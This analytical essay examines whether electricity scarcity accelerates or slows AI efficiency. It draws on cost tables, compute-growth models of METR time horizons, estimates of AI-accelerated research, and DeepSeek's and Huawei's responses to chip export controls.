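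AI efficiency is clearly rising even without scarcity, but nobody knows precisely how fast, so any gains caused by scarcity are hard to detect. If the background rate could be anywhere from 2× to 13× a year, an extra 20% from scarcity would not be visible in prices.

### Chips cost far more than their electricity

Developers had strong reasons to economize before power was scarce, because computing is expensive and electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, estimates that a hypothetical 10 GW cluster would cost about $150 billion for Nvidia server racks and $90 billion for data center construction. The table spreads the server cost over five years and the construction cost over fifteen, and assumes that the cluster runs at full power and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out interest,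 staff and repairs.

| Cost of a 10 GW cluster | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Server racks | $30 billion | 70% |
| Construction | $6 billion | 14% |
| Electricity | $7 billion | 16% |

Spending in 2026 looks similar. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The highest forecasts put its capacity at 6 GW at the end of the year. Even running that much at full power all quarter would have cost about $1.1 billion in electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly a tenth of what it spent.

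Chips have also been hard to buy at any price. Epoch AI still described demand for them as outstripping supply in November 2026.

A chip shortage gives developers much the same incentive as a power limit. At the 100 MW site in the previous section, doing the same work with 10% fewer operations was worth $67 million a year without a power limit and $111 million with one. The lower figure assumes that the operator can buy as many chips as it wants. If it can't, the improvement is worth $111 million even when power is plentiful, because it gets more work out of a fixed number of chips. A power limit would then add nothing to the reward for better algorithms. It would still raise the value of improvements that save only electricity, provided the operator had spare chips to run on the saved power.

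### More power by other routes

AI can also keep growing during a grid shortage because developers get power elsewhere, and that growth does not come from better chips or algorithms.

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, December 2025), Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The costs of the 10 GW cluster support Ostrovsky's point that companies that can afford the chips can afford the power. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cluster's total yearly cost by only 16%.

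Delay can cost much more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a 1 GW data center loses about $10 billion in revenue for every quarter it is late, according to a Chinese report on the US power bottleneck, *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026). That estimate may be high, since Huang sells the chips that would fill such a data center and his figure is four times the revenue per megawatt assumed for the 100 MW site. But a quarter's electricity for 1 GW costs only about $175 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if Huang's estimate is ten times too high, the developer would do better to pay several times the normal price for power than to wait.

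Gas turbines are in short supply, so some companies are converting engines from retired aircraft into generators. xAI has installed eight of these in Mississippi. Liu quotes an energy analyst who says speed matters more than cost or efficiency, and that converted generators can get a data center running in two years.

On-site gas is harder for the largest data centers to use because they need a major pipeline. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Local regulators have since blocked permits for a gas pipeline to a large data center in New Mexico. In September 2026 Oracle, which is due to use the site, warned the developer that it would delay payment if the project was not running on time in 2028.

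Solar power with batteries avoids the pipeline but needs a lot of equipment. Where panels average a fifth of their rated output, a 1 GW data center would need about 5 GW of panels and 18 GWh of batteries to run nearly around the clock. In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity and that the problem is getting it to where data centers need it.

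Hyperdimensional's *out of thin air* explains that flexible demand uses the grid's spare capacity, which exists because utilities build for the hottest or coldest day of the year. Data centers could free up 76 GW in the United States by cutting back for the equivalent of only about 22 hours a year. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* proposes that data centers act as a shock absorber for the grid, which would help it take on more wind and solar power.

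Companies can also build abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but that grid capacity, permits and political support there are becoming tighter constraints. Gulf states are offering energy and capital, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site alone.

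### Training over several sites

A developer that can't get 10 GW in one place may be able to get a few hundred megawatts in many places. In an October 2025 Epoch AI study, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov examined whether a single training run could use power scattered this way. Their design places data centers near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and links the data centers in a ring with 4,800 km of optical fiber. Together, the data centers could do 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days, roughly 100 times the largest training run at the time.

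Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of training data, an arrangement called data parallelism. The sites then combine their calculated changes to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and update every copy before starting the next batch. The run would need about 1.8 million updates, so each has to take less than 4.8 seconds. Sevilla and Troynikov allow a quarter of a second of that for communication, which would add at most five days to the run even if computing stopped while the sites communicated.

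The example model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the sites have to exchange about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits per update. A link that carries 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, needs 0.19 seconds to send them. The signal's travel time around the ring adds 0.024 seconds, so the total is within the limit. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

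The technical side of the argument has held up well. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 across many sites, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Lockwood notes in *multicluster training* that Nvidia has been updating its standard software to support communication between data centers. Google DeepMind (April 2026) described a method that can also combine different generations of chips in one training run. In its experiments, the resulting models performed as well as those trained on a single type of chip. The method lets a developer keep using older chips at sites that already have power.

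Sevilla and Troynikov expected companies to prefer large campuses for as long as they could get them, because a training run spread over many sites is more complex and has more points of failure. The largest sites have kept growing since then, which fits that expectation. Multi-site training only helps a developer use spare power in different places, so it would not help under a cap on the industry's total power use.

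### How far the other routes go

Epoch AI's broader claim that power is a weaker bottleneck than people think is more disputed. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing. In October 2026 Goldman Sachs warned that the grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, as Mills reported in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (2026).

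Morgan Stanley's latest projection, which Liu cites, shows how much the other routes could contribute. It puts US data center demand at 97 GW by 2028, with a shortfall of 70 GW. Gas generation, fuel cells and nuclear power at data centers would reduce the shortfall to 33 GW. This would raise the available power from 27 GW to 64 GW and lower the efficiency needed to do all the planned work from 3.6 to 1.5 times the expected level. Measured in doublings, the extra efficiency needed would fall by about two thirds. These figures cover all data centers, including those that do no AI work.

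Epoch AI's argument about cost still holds, but developers also face obstacles that are mostly political, and paying more for electricity does little to remove them. Huxiu reports that Texas froze grid connections and air permits for data centers in August 2026, pending an audit. From July to early November, developers canceled at least 21 large US data center projects, compared with 23 in all of 2025. Anthropic listed moratoriums as a business risk in its IPO prospectus.

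The other routes may also run out if demand keeps growing. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, starts from a projection that US AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. If they kept growing at that rate, they would need 500 GW by 2035, more electricity than all US customers buy today.

### Gains that scarcity brings forward

Supporters of the scarcity view can reply that a shortage can hasten a gain that would have come anyway. For example, it can lead developers to replace old chips early. Suppose this year's chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt as last year's. If power grows 2.3-fold in a year, developers will add new chips and keep the old ones, so average performance per watt will rise 1.23-fold. If power stays flat but chips remain available, developers could replace every old chip and raise the average 1.4-fold.

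The new chips would have existed with or without the shortage. But the shortage has made developers' average performance per watt 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. This is an induced gain, and it offsets about 16% of that year's slowdown. Even if developers replaced all their chips every year, which would be very expensive, the offset would fall to about 8% by the third year. Their average performance per watt can't exceed that of the newest chips, while the loss from missing power keeps compounding.

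Bringing research forward has a similar limit. If a shortage leads designers to finish one chip generation a year early, the extra efficiency lasts only for that year, unless later generations also come early.

The two views therefore disagree about how much faster efficiency improves during a shortage. For home appliances, both background and induced gains were substantial. For AI, the price record shows no acceleration so far, but this is weak evidence against induced gains because no power limit has yet constrained the whole industry.

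## The view that scarcity slows efficiency too

A third view is that a power shortage slows algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In the previous section, algorithms improved equally fast in both futures, with and without a shortage. On this view, they would improve more slowly in the future with a shortage, so the offset would be negative.

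Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled this view in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They concluded that if compute grows half as fast, AI capability also grows half as fast.

### Measuring capability in human working time

Their measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes humans. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5,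 released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. The horizon measures task difficulty, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The test tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and answers a computer can grade.

### From compute growth to capability growth

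Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

The second is a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate. Algorithmic efficiency improves at a rate that depends on experimental compute E and on how good algorithms already are:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

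Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experimental compute speeds it up, while past success slows it down because the easy ideas are gone. For algorithms to keep improving by the same percentage each year, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. This happens when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

So steady algorithmic progress requires steady growth in experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate, and the result is

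growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at roughly constant rates for years, from which Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant too. Growth in the horizon is then proportional to growth in compute.

The table applies these equations with γ = 0.454 and λ/β = 0.95, both of which the paper uses. Growth is counted in doublings, so half of fourfold growth (two doublings) is twofold growth (one doubling).

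| Yearly growth | Compute grows 4× | Compute grows 2×, algorithms unaffected | Compute grows 2×, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4× | 2× | 2× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.7× | 3.7× | 1.9× |
| Effective compute | 15× | 7.5× | 3.9× |
| Time to double the horizon | 6.8 months | 9.1 months | 13.6 months |

The middle column shows the background view, and the right-hand column shows the view of Whitfill and colleagues. In their view, slower algorithmic progress nearly doubles the loss of effective compute, an offset of about −95%.

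Algorithmic progress would take time to settle at its new rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half the adjustment takes months when compute grows as fast as it has been, and somewhat longer when it grows more slowly. If compute stopped growing, their second equation implies that algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line for models that use the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes, which the developer trained with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute.

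Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points, mostly time horizons that they inferred from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, so the ratio of text to model size varied. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have trained an equally good model, which raised the explained variation to 94.9%. On the adjusted slope, ten times as much training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

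This supports the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive. It provides little evidence about the second, more disputed equation. Algorithms barely differ within a family, so the comparison can't show what happens to research when experimental compute runs short.

The model gives a plausible rate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5× a year, which is close to the 3× that Ho and colleagues found by other methods. But the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.9× to 37×.

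### Adding researchers

The basic model leaves out the people who do the research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add them by replacing E in the second equation with a mixture of experimental compute and labor. They give labor about two thirds of the weight and assume that the number of staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

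The total slowdown is almost the same in both models, but its causes differ. In the basic model, half of the lost growth comes from less training compute and half from slower algorithmic progress. With researchers included, about three quarters comes directly from training compute, and the offset is only about −31%. The total barely changes because the number of researchers grows slowly, so compute still drives most of the progress.

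Whitfill and colleagues also point out that hiring could slow along with compute, since the same investment pays for both, and that if it does, the full 50% applies again. Hiring is more likely to slow when money runs short than when electricity does, because a developer that can't get power for more chips may well have more money for researchers.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030 to estimate dates with the model. On this forecast, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. AI models would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be about seven years.

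Delays are longer at 80% reliability because the 80% horizon is much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability but about 70 minutes at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 80% horizon therefore has to increase more to reach a given length, and more of that increase comes after compute growth has slowed.

The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data would lengthen the projected delay. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. They therefore treat their main projections as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute are diminishing.

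### What has happened to time horizons since

Time horizons have grown much faster than the old trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates using a larger set of tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, down from its earlier estimate of 165. It published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that pace holds, models will be able to finish one-month tasks around the middle of 2027, before the compute slowdown in OpenAI's forecast and years before either of the projected dates.

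METR's time horizons are more uncertain than the rate at which they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways. Plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

Easier steps don't explain the acceleration either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago.

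Under strict proportionality, compute growth would have had to rise from 4× a year to about 15× for the doubling time to fall from 7 months to 3.6. It has actually been only about 4 to 5× a year, so something other than compute has sped up progress. Part of the speedup may be temporary, if developers have been moving compute into more productive kinds of training, but AI models have also begun to do much of the research.

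### AI systems as researchers

Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster on a fixed stock of computers. They do so by assuming that compute is the only input to research.

The best evidence on how much AI now contributes to AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the increase. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and sees no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Its estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the method. Outsiders can't check most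 of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, each unit of research compute becomes more valuable, so Anthropic would have good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below half once this extra compute is counted. The calculation uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. By that formula, halving research compute slows progress by 27%, and developers would need about 76% more labor to restore the old pace.

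Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar formula that weights labor and experimental compute equally. Under this formula, labor would have to speed up four- to ninefold to double the pace of overall progress, and perhaps tenfold by now, because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12×. A shortage of experimental compute can therefore waste much of the extra labor and still leave research going faster than before.

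Fast-growing AI labor would also weaken the main result of Whitfill and colleagues. If it made the effective research workforce grow 10× a year instead of 1.6×, the version of their model that includes labor implies that cutting compute growth from 4× to 2× a year would slow growth in the time horizon by about 28%.

All these formulas let labor replace compute to some extent. *Directed Technical Change* made the effect of scarcity depend on the elasticity of substitution, which matters here too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether research labor and research compute are complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, researchers with too few chips soon run out of useful work, however many researchers there are, and the basic model is about right. If they are good substitutes, AI labor could replace much of the missing compute.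 But AI labor also runs on chips, so a limit on a developer's total power restricts the labor as well as the experiments.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much AI would have to boost AI research for progress to accelerate with no growth in compute or staff. Each one-point rise in capability, measured on an index compiled by Epoch AI, would need to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the first coding agents appeared. At that rate, AI labor can soften the effect of a freeze on compute, but progress would still gradually slow. However, the 9% is a rough average, and there is evidence that the gain per point has been rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of these researchers wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

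### A milder version

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that research needs compute but that better AI models also speed it up. The paper concerns a possible agreement between rival countries to pause frontier AI, and whether each would have time to respond if the other secretly carried on. Its equation for the pace of progress is

pace = φ × (research compute)^ε

where φ is the productivity of research with current AI models, and ε, the research elasticity, is 1/2. Quadrupling research compute therefore doubles the pace, and cutting it to a quarter halves the pace.

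In Gan's scenario, productivity rises tenfold between an AI model that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and the transition takes 18 months. If compute stayed fixed from the start, the same equations imply that the transition would take about 32 months. Progress would still speed up, because the models doing the research keep getting better, but in the basic model of Whitfill and colleagues, it would keep slowing down.

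Gan chose 1/2 for an illustrative scenario rather than estimating it from data. It is close to the 0.45 in Tadepalli's formula, but Gan's pace covers all capability research, including training, while Tadepalli's covers only software. The tenfold rise in productivity is also an assumption and affects the result at least as much.

### Longer waits for larger computers

Compute growth may slow even if power is plentiful. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning an AI model and deploying it, because larger investments run into constraints that take longer to overcome.

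| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

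Investors are unlikely to spend a thousand times more in one step, because they can't be sure of the returns. They prefer to increase spending perhaps tenfold, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide again, so longer lead times mean a longer wait before each decision. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars by about 2030. With longer lead times, it would reach that size about five years later, and growth over the decade would average about 1.5× a year.

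Epoch AI expects researchers to run fewer or smaller experiments as a result, which would make new algorithms harder to find. Training runs could keep growing at the old rate for another year or two if developers moved compute into them from other uses. That would protect the next few models but leave less compute for the research behind later ones. Developers short of power would face the same choice.

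Investors might also commit money earlier if they had better ways to predict returns, and companies can start applying for permits before they have funding. Growth showed no sign of slowing in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both on course to more than double their power capacity. Still, if Epoch AI is right about the years ahead, compute growth would fall below its recent trend even without a power limit, so forecasts that extend that trend overstate how much compute the limit would take away.

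## What DeepSeek and other Chinese developers show

DeepSeek is the usual example of scarcity making AI more efficient, but it was short of advanced chips, not electricity. China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States (Heffernan, 2026, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*). DeepSeek's record is therefore at most indirect evidence of how developers respond to a power shortage, though it can show whether a capable company short of computing finds savings that others miss, and how much of the shortage those savings offset.

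The United States first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that met the new rules, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. R1, the model that made the company famous, is a further-trained version of V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, explains that the H800 is similar to the H100, but its links to neighboring chips are slower, carrying 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The controls also limited how many chips DeepSeek could use. Its network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand.

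### How V3 saves computing

Most of the saving in arithmetic comes from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters to process every token. Most layers of V3 instead contain 256 small subnetworks, called experts, and one more that every token uses. For each token, the model scores the 256 experts and uses the eight with the highest scores. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's dense Qwen 2.5 72B and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B.

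This only works well if the experts share the work evenly, because chips that hold unpopular experts sit idle. Earlier designs penalized the model during training for uneven use, which could make it less capable. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an alternative. The training software adds a small adjustment to each expert's score, then lowers the adjustment when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is underused.

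DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory. As a model writes, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. V3 stores a much shorter list, from which it can reconstruct the full set. The list takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the saving lets the same chips serve more users at once.

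V3 does most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so software has to scale values to fit, and one extreme value can ruin the precision of the rest. DeepSeek limited this problem by scaling values in small groups, such as 128 at a time. DeepSeek also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test with 4,096 terms. Its software therefore moves the running total to full 32-bit precision after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

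The experts in each layer are spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips have to send tokens to one another. These transfers took about as long as the computing itself, so chips that waited for each one would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, lets the chips work on one batch of data while they send another, which removes almost all of the delay. The transfers still occupy up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip.

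### Which savings answered the chip limits

Only some of these methods were a response to the H800's slow links. The clearest example is a routing limit that sends each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. Chips within each server then pass it on. This reduces traffic over the slowest connections by up to half. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each multiplication among several chips and needs fast links between them.

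| Method | Main saving | Relation to the H800's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | About 90% fewer operations per token than Llama 3.1 405B | Useful on any chip |
| Compressed attention memory | 86% less memory per token than Llama 3.1 405B | Useful on any chip |
| 8-bit training | Up to twice the speed | Equally possible on an H100 |
| Overlapping communication with computing | Up to half of chip time | More valuable with slow links |
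| Four-server limit on routing | Up to half of the traffic between servers | Designed for the H800's links |

The methods aimed at the slow links seem mainly to have kept those links from lowering chip utilization. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.664 million chip-hours, or 386 trillion operations per second per chip. That is 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak, an ordinary utilization rate, and half that percentage of its 8-bit peak.

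Software could not fully make up for the limits of DeepSeek's hardware. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network between H800 servers would limit V3 to 67 tokens per second for one user. The theoretical limit would be about 1,200 with the links in Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which US rules keep out of China.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It counted the chip-hours and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2.

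| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training to follow instructions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This figure covers about 57 days on the cluster. According to the technical report, it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. It is therefore comparable with the cost of another company's final training run, but not with that company's yearly spending on AI.

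In one of the excluded experiments, DeepSeek tested a single technique, 8-bit training, on a model about the size of its earlier V2. It trained the model once in 8-bit and once in 16-bit arithmetic, on roughly a trillion tokens each time. At V2's 155 billion operations per token, the two runs together took about 8% as much computing as training V3. Renting the whole cluster for a year at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $36 million. An efficient training run can therefore depend on a lot of experimental compute, which is why some people think scarcity slows efficiency research.

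Electricity was a minor expense. If each H800 drew its rated 700 watts, and other equipment and cooling brought the total to 2.5 times that, the cluster would draw about 3.6 megawatts. The whole run would use 4.9 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $390,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 7% of the published cost.

In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on the output of American models, and said this had let DeepSeek understate its costs. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek's count of chip-hours may still be accurate, but its stated cost would leave out what other companies paid to develop the models that produced some of its training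 data.

### Whether scarcity caused the savings

Many of DeepSeek's ideas are older than the chip controls or came from companies with plenty of chips. Google researchers published GShard, a large mixture-of-experts model, by 2021. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time before V3 became the first large open model to use it. DeepSeek had already combined mixture of experts with compressed attention memory in V2. Most of these ideas did not come from scarcity, though it may have led DeepSeek to push them further than others did.

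The shortage was also milder than it first appeared. Winter-Levy noted that DeepSeek bought most of its chips while the sales were legal. The United States did not ban the H800 until October 2023, so DeepSeek had about a year to buy a chip that was nearly as good as the H100 for most purposes.

A lack of money could have had the same effect as a lack of chips. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese labs' shortage of computing to both export controls and limited capital. Zhao and colleagues also describe the cost of huge clusters as a barrier for smaller teams, and mention the French company Mistral, which faced no US chip ban, as another startup trying to build leading models despite that barrier.

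Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, disagreed in 2024, saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Two years later he told investors that his team knew what to build and how to train it but lacked the computing power, according to *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (冀, 2026). This is good evidence that the shortage was real, and therefore that DeepSeek had a strong reason to economize. But Liang evidently thinks the company would have made more progress with more chips, so his statements give little support to the idea that the savings made up for the shortage.

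Another objection, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei made in January 2025, is that V3 was no cheaper to train than expected from the existing trend. He estimated that training costs fell about fourfold a year and judged V3 somewhat weaker than American models trained about a year earlier. On that basis, a cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been normal. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so he has an interest in the question.

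Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B leads to a different conclusion. Meta released Llama five months before V3 and trained it on a similar amount of text, yet V3 matched or beat it with about a tenth of the computing. Algorithmic progress of 3× to 10× a year would reduce the computing needed by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.6 over five months. Llama is a weak standard, though, because Meta chose a dense design when more efficient ones were already known. V3 was clearly ahead of the best open American model, but there is no good evidence that its methods were ahead of the unpublished ones at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

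### Learning from American models

Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a more capable one, is another possible explanation. As with DistilBERT, it saves computing only once a larger model exists. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US officials in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes the practice as spreading and as a possible way around the chip controls.

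Anthropic would benefit from tighter rules, but the experience of the Chinese company Z.AI supports its view. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved defenses against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Chinese labs' low costs came only from better algorithms, those defenses would not have delayed the release.

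It is unclear how much of the saving comes from distillation. V3's low computing per token follows from the model's design, not from distillation. But distillation could explain why the model was so capable for the computing it used. If so, estimates of DeepSeek's algorithmic efficiency include capability that came from larger American models.

### Huawei uses more power to make up for weaker chips

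Under the controls, Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, can't use the most advanced foreign factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers rated Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100. The gap has grown since then. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, David Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

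Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
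| Operations per joule | 0.54 trillion | 1.24 trillion |

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 does 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's system but uses 3.9 times as much power, so its performance per watt is less than half of Nvidia's. A developer with a fixed power supply would lose more than half its computing by choosing Huawei's system. The design makes sense in China, where power is easier to get than good chips. It also suits DeepSeek's models, because developers can spread the models' many experts over many chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) examines how DeepSeek's models would run on the system.

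The theory of induced innovation predicts this, since Huawei saved the scarce input by using more of the plentiful one. Some of the inefficiency was unavoidable, because chips from older factories use more power for the same work. But Huawei chose to build a system with hundreds of these chips, which multiplied the extra power use and would make little sense under a power limit.

### Chinese labs under tighter limits in 2026

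By September 2026 many analysts thought Chinese labs had come close to their American rivals by being more efficient. Osmonbekov quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, who points to more efficient attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others. In the standard method, doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Burke credits Chinese labs with algorithms that cut this work about tenfold by picking out the most relevant tokens. He thinks the labs found them because they had less computing power, while American labs at first relied on more hardware.

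Chinese models also cost customers less. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that they handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American models. American models still do better on the hardest tasks.

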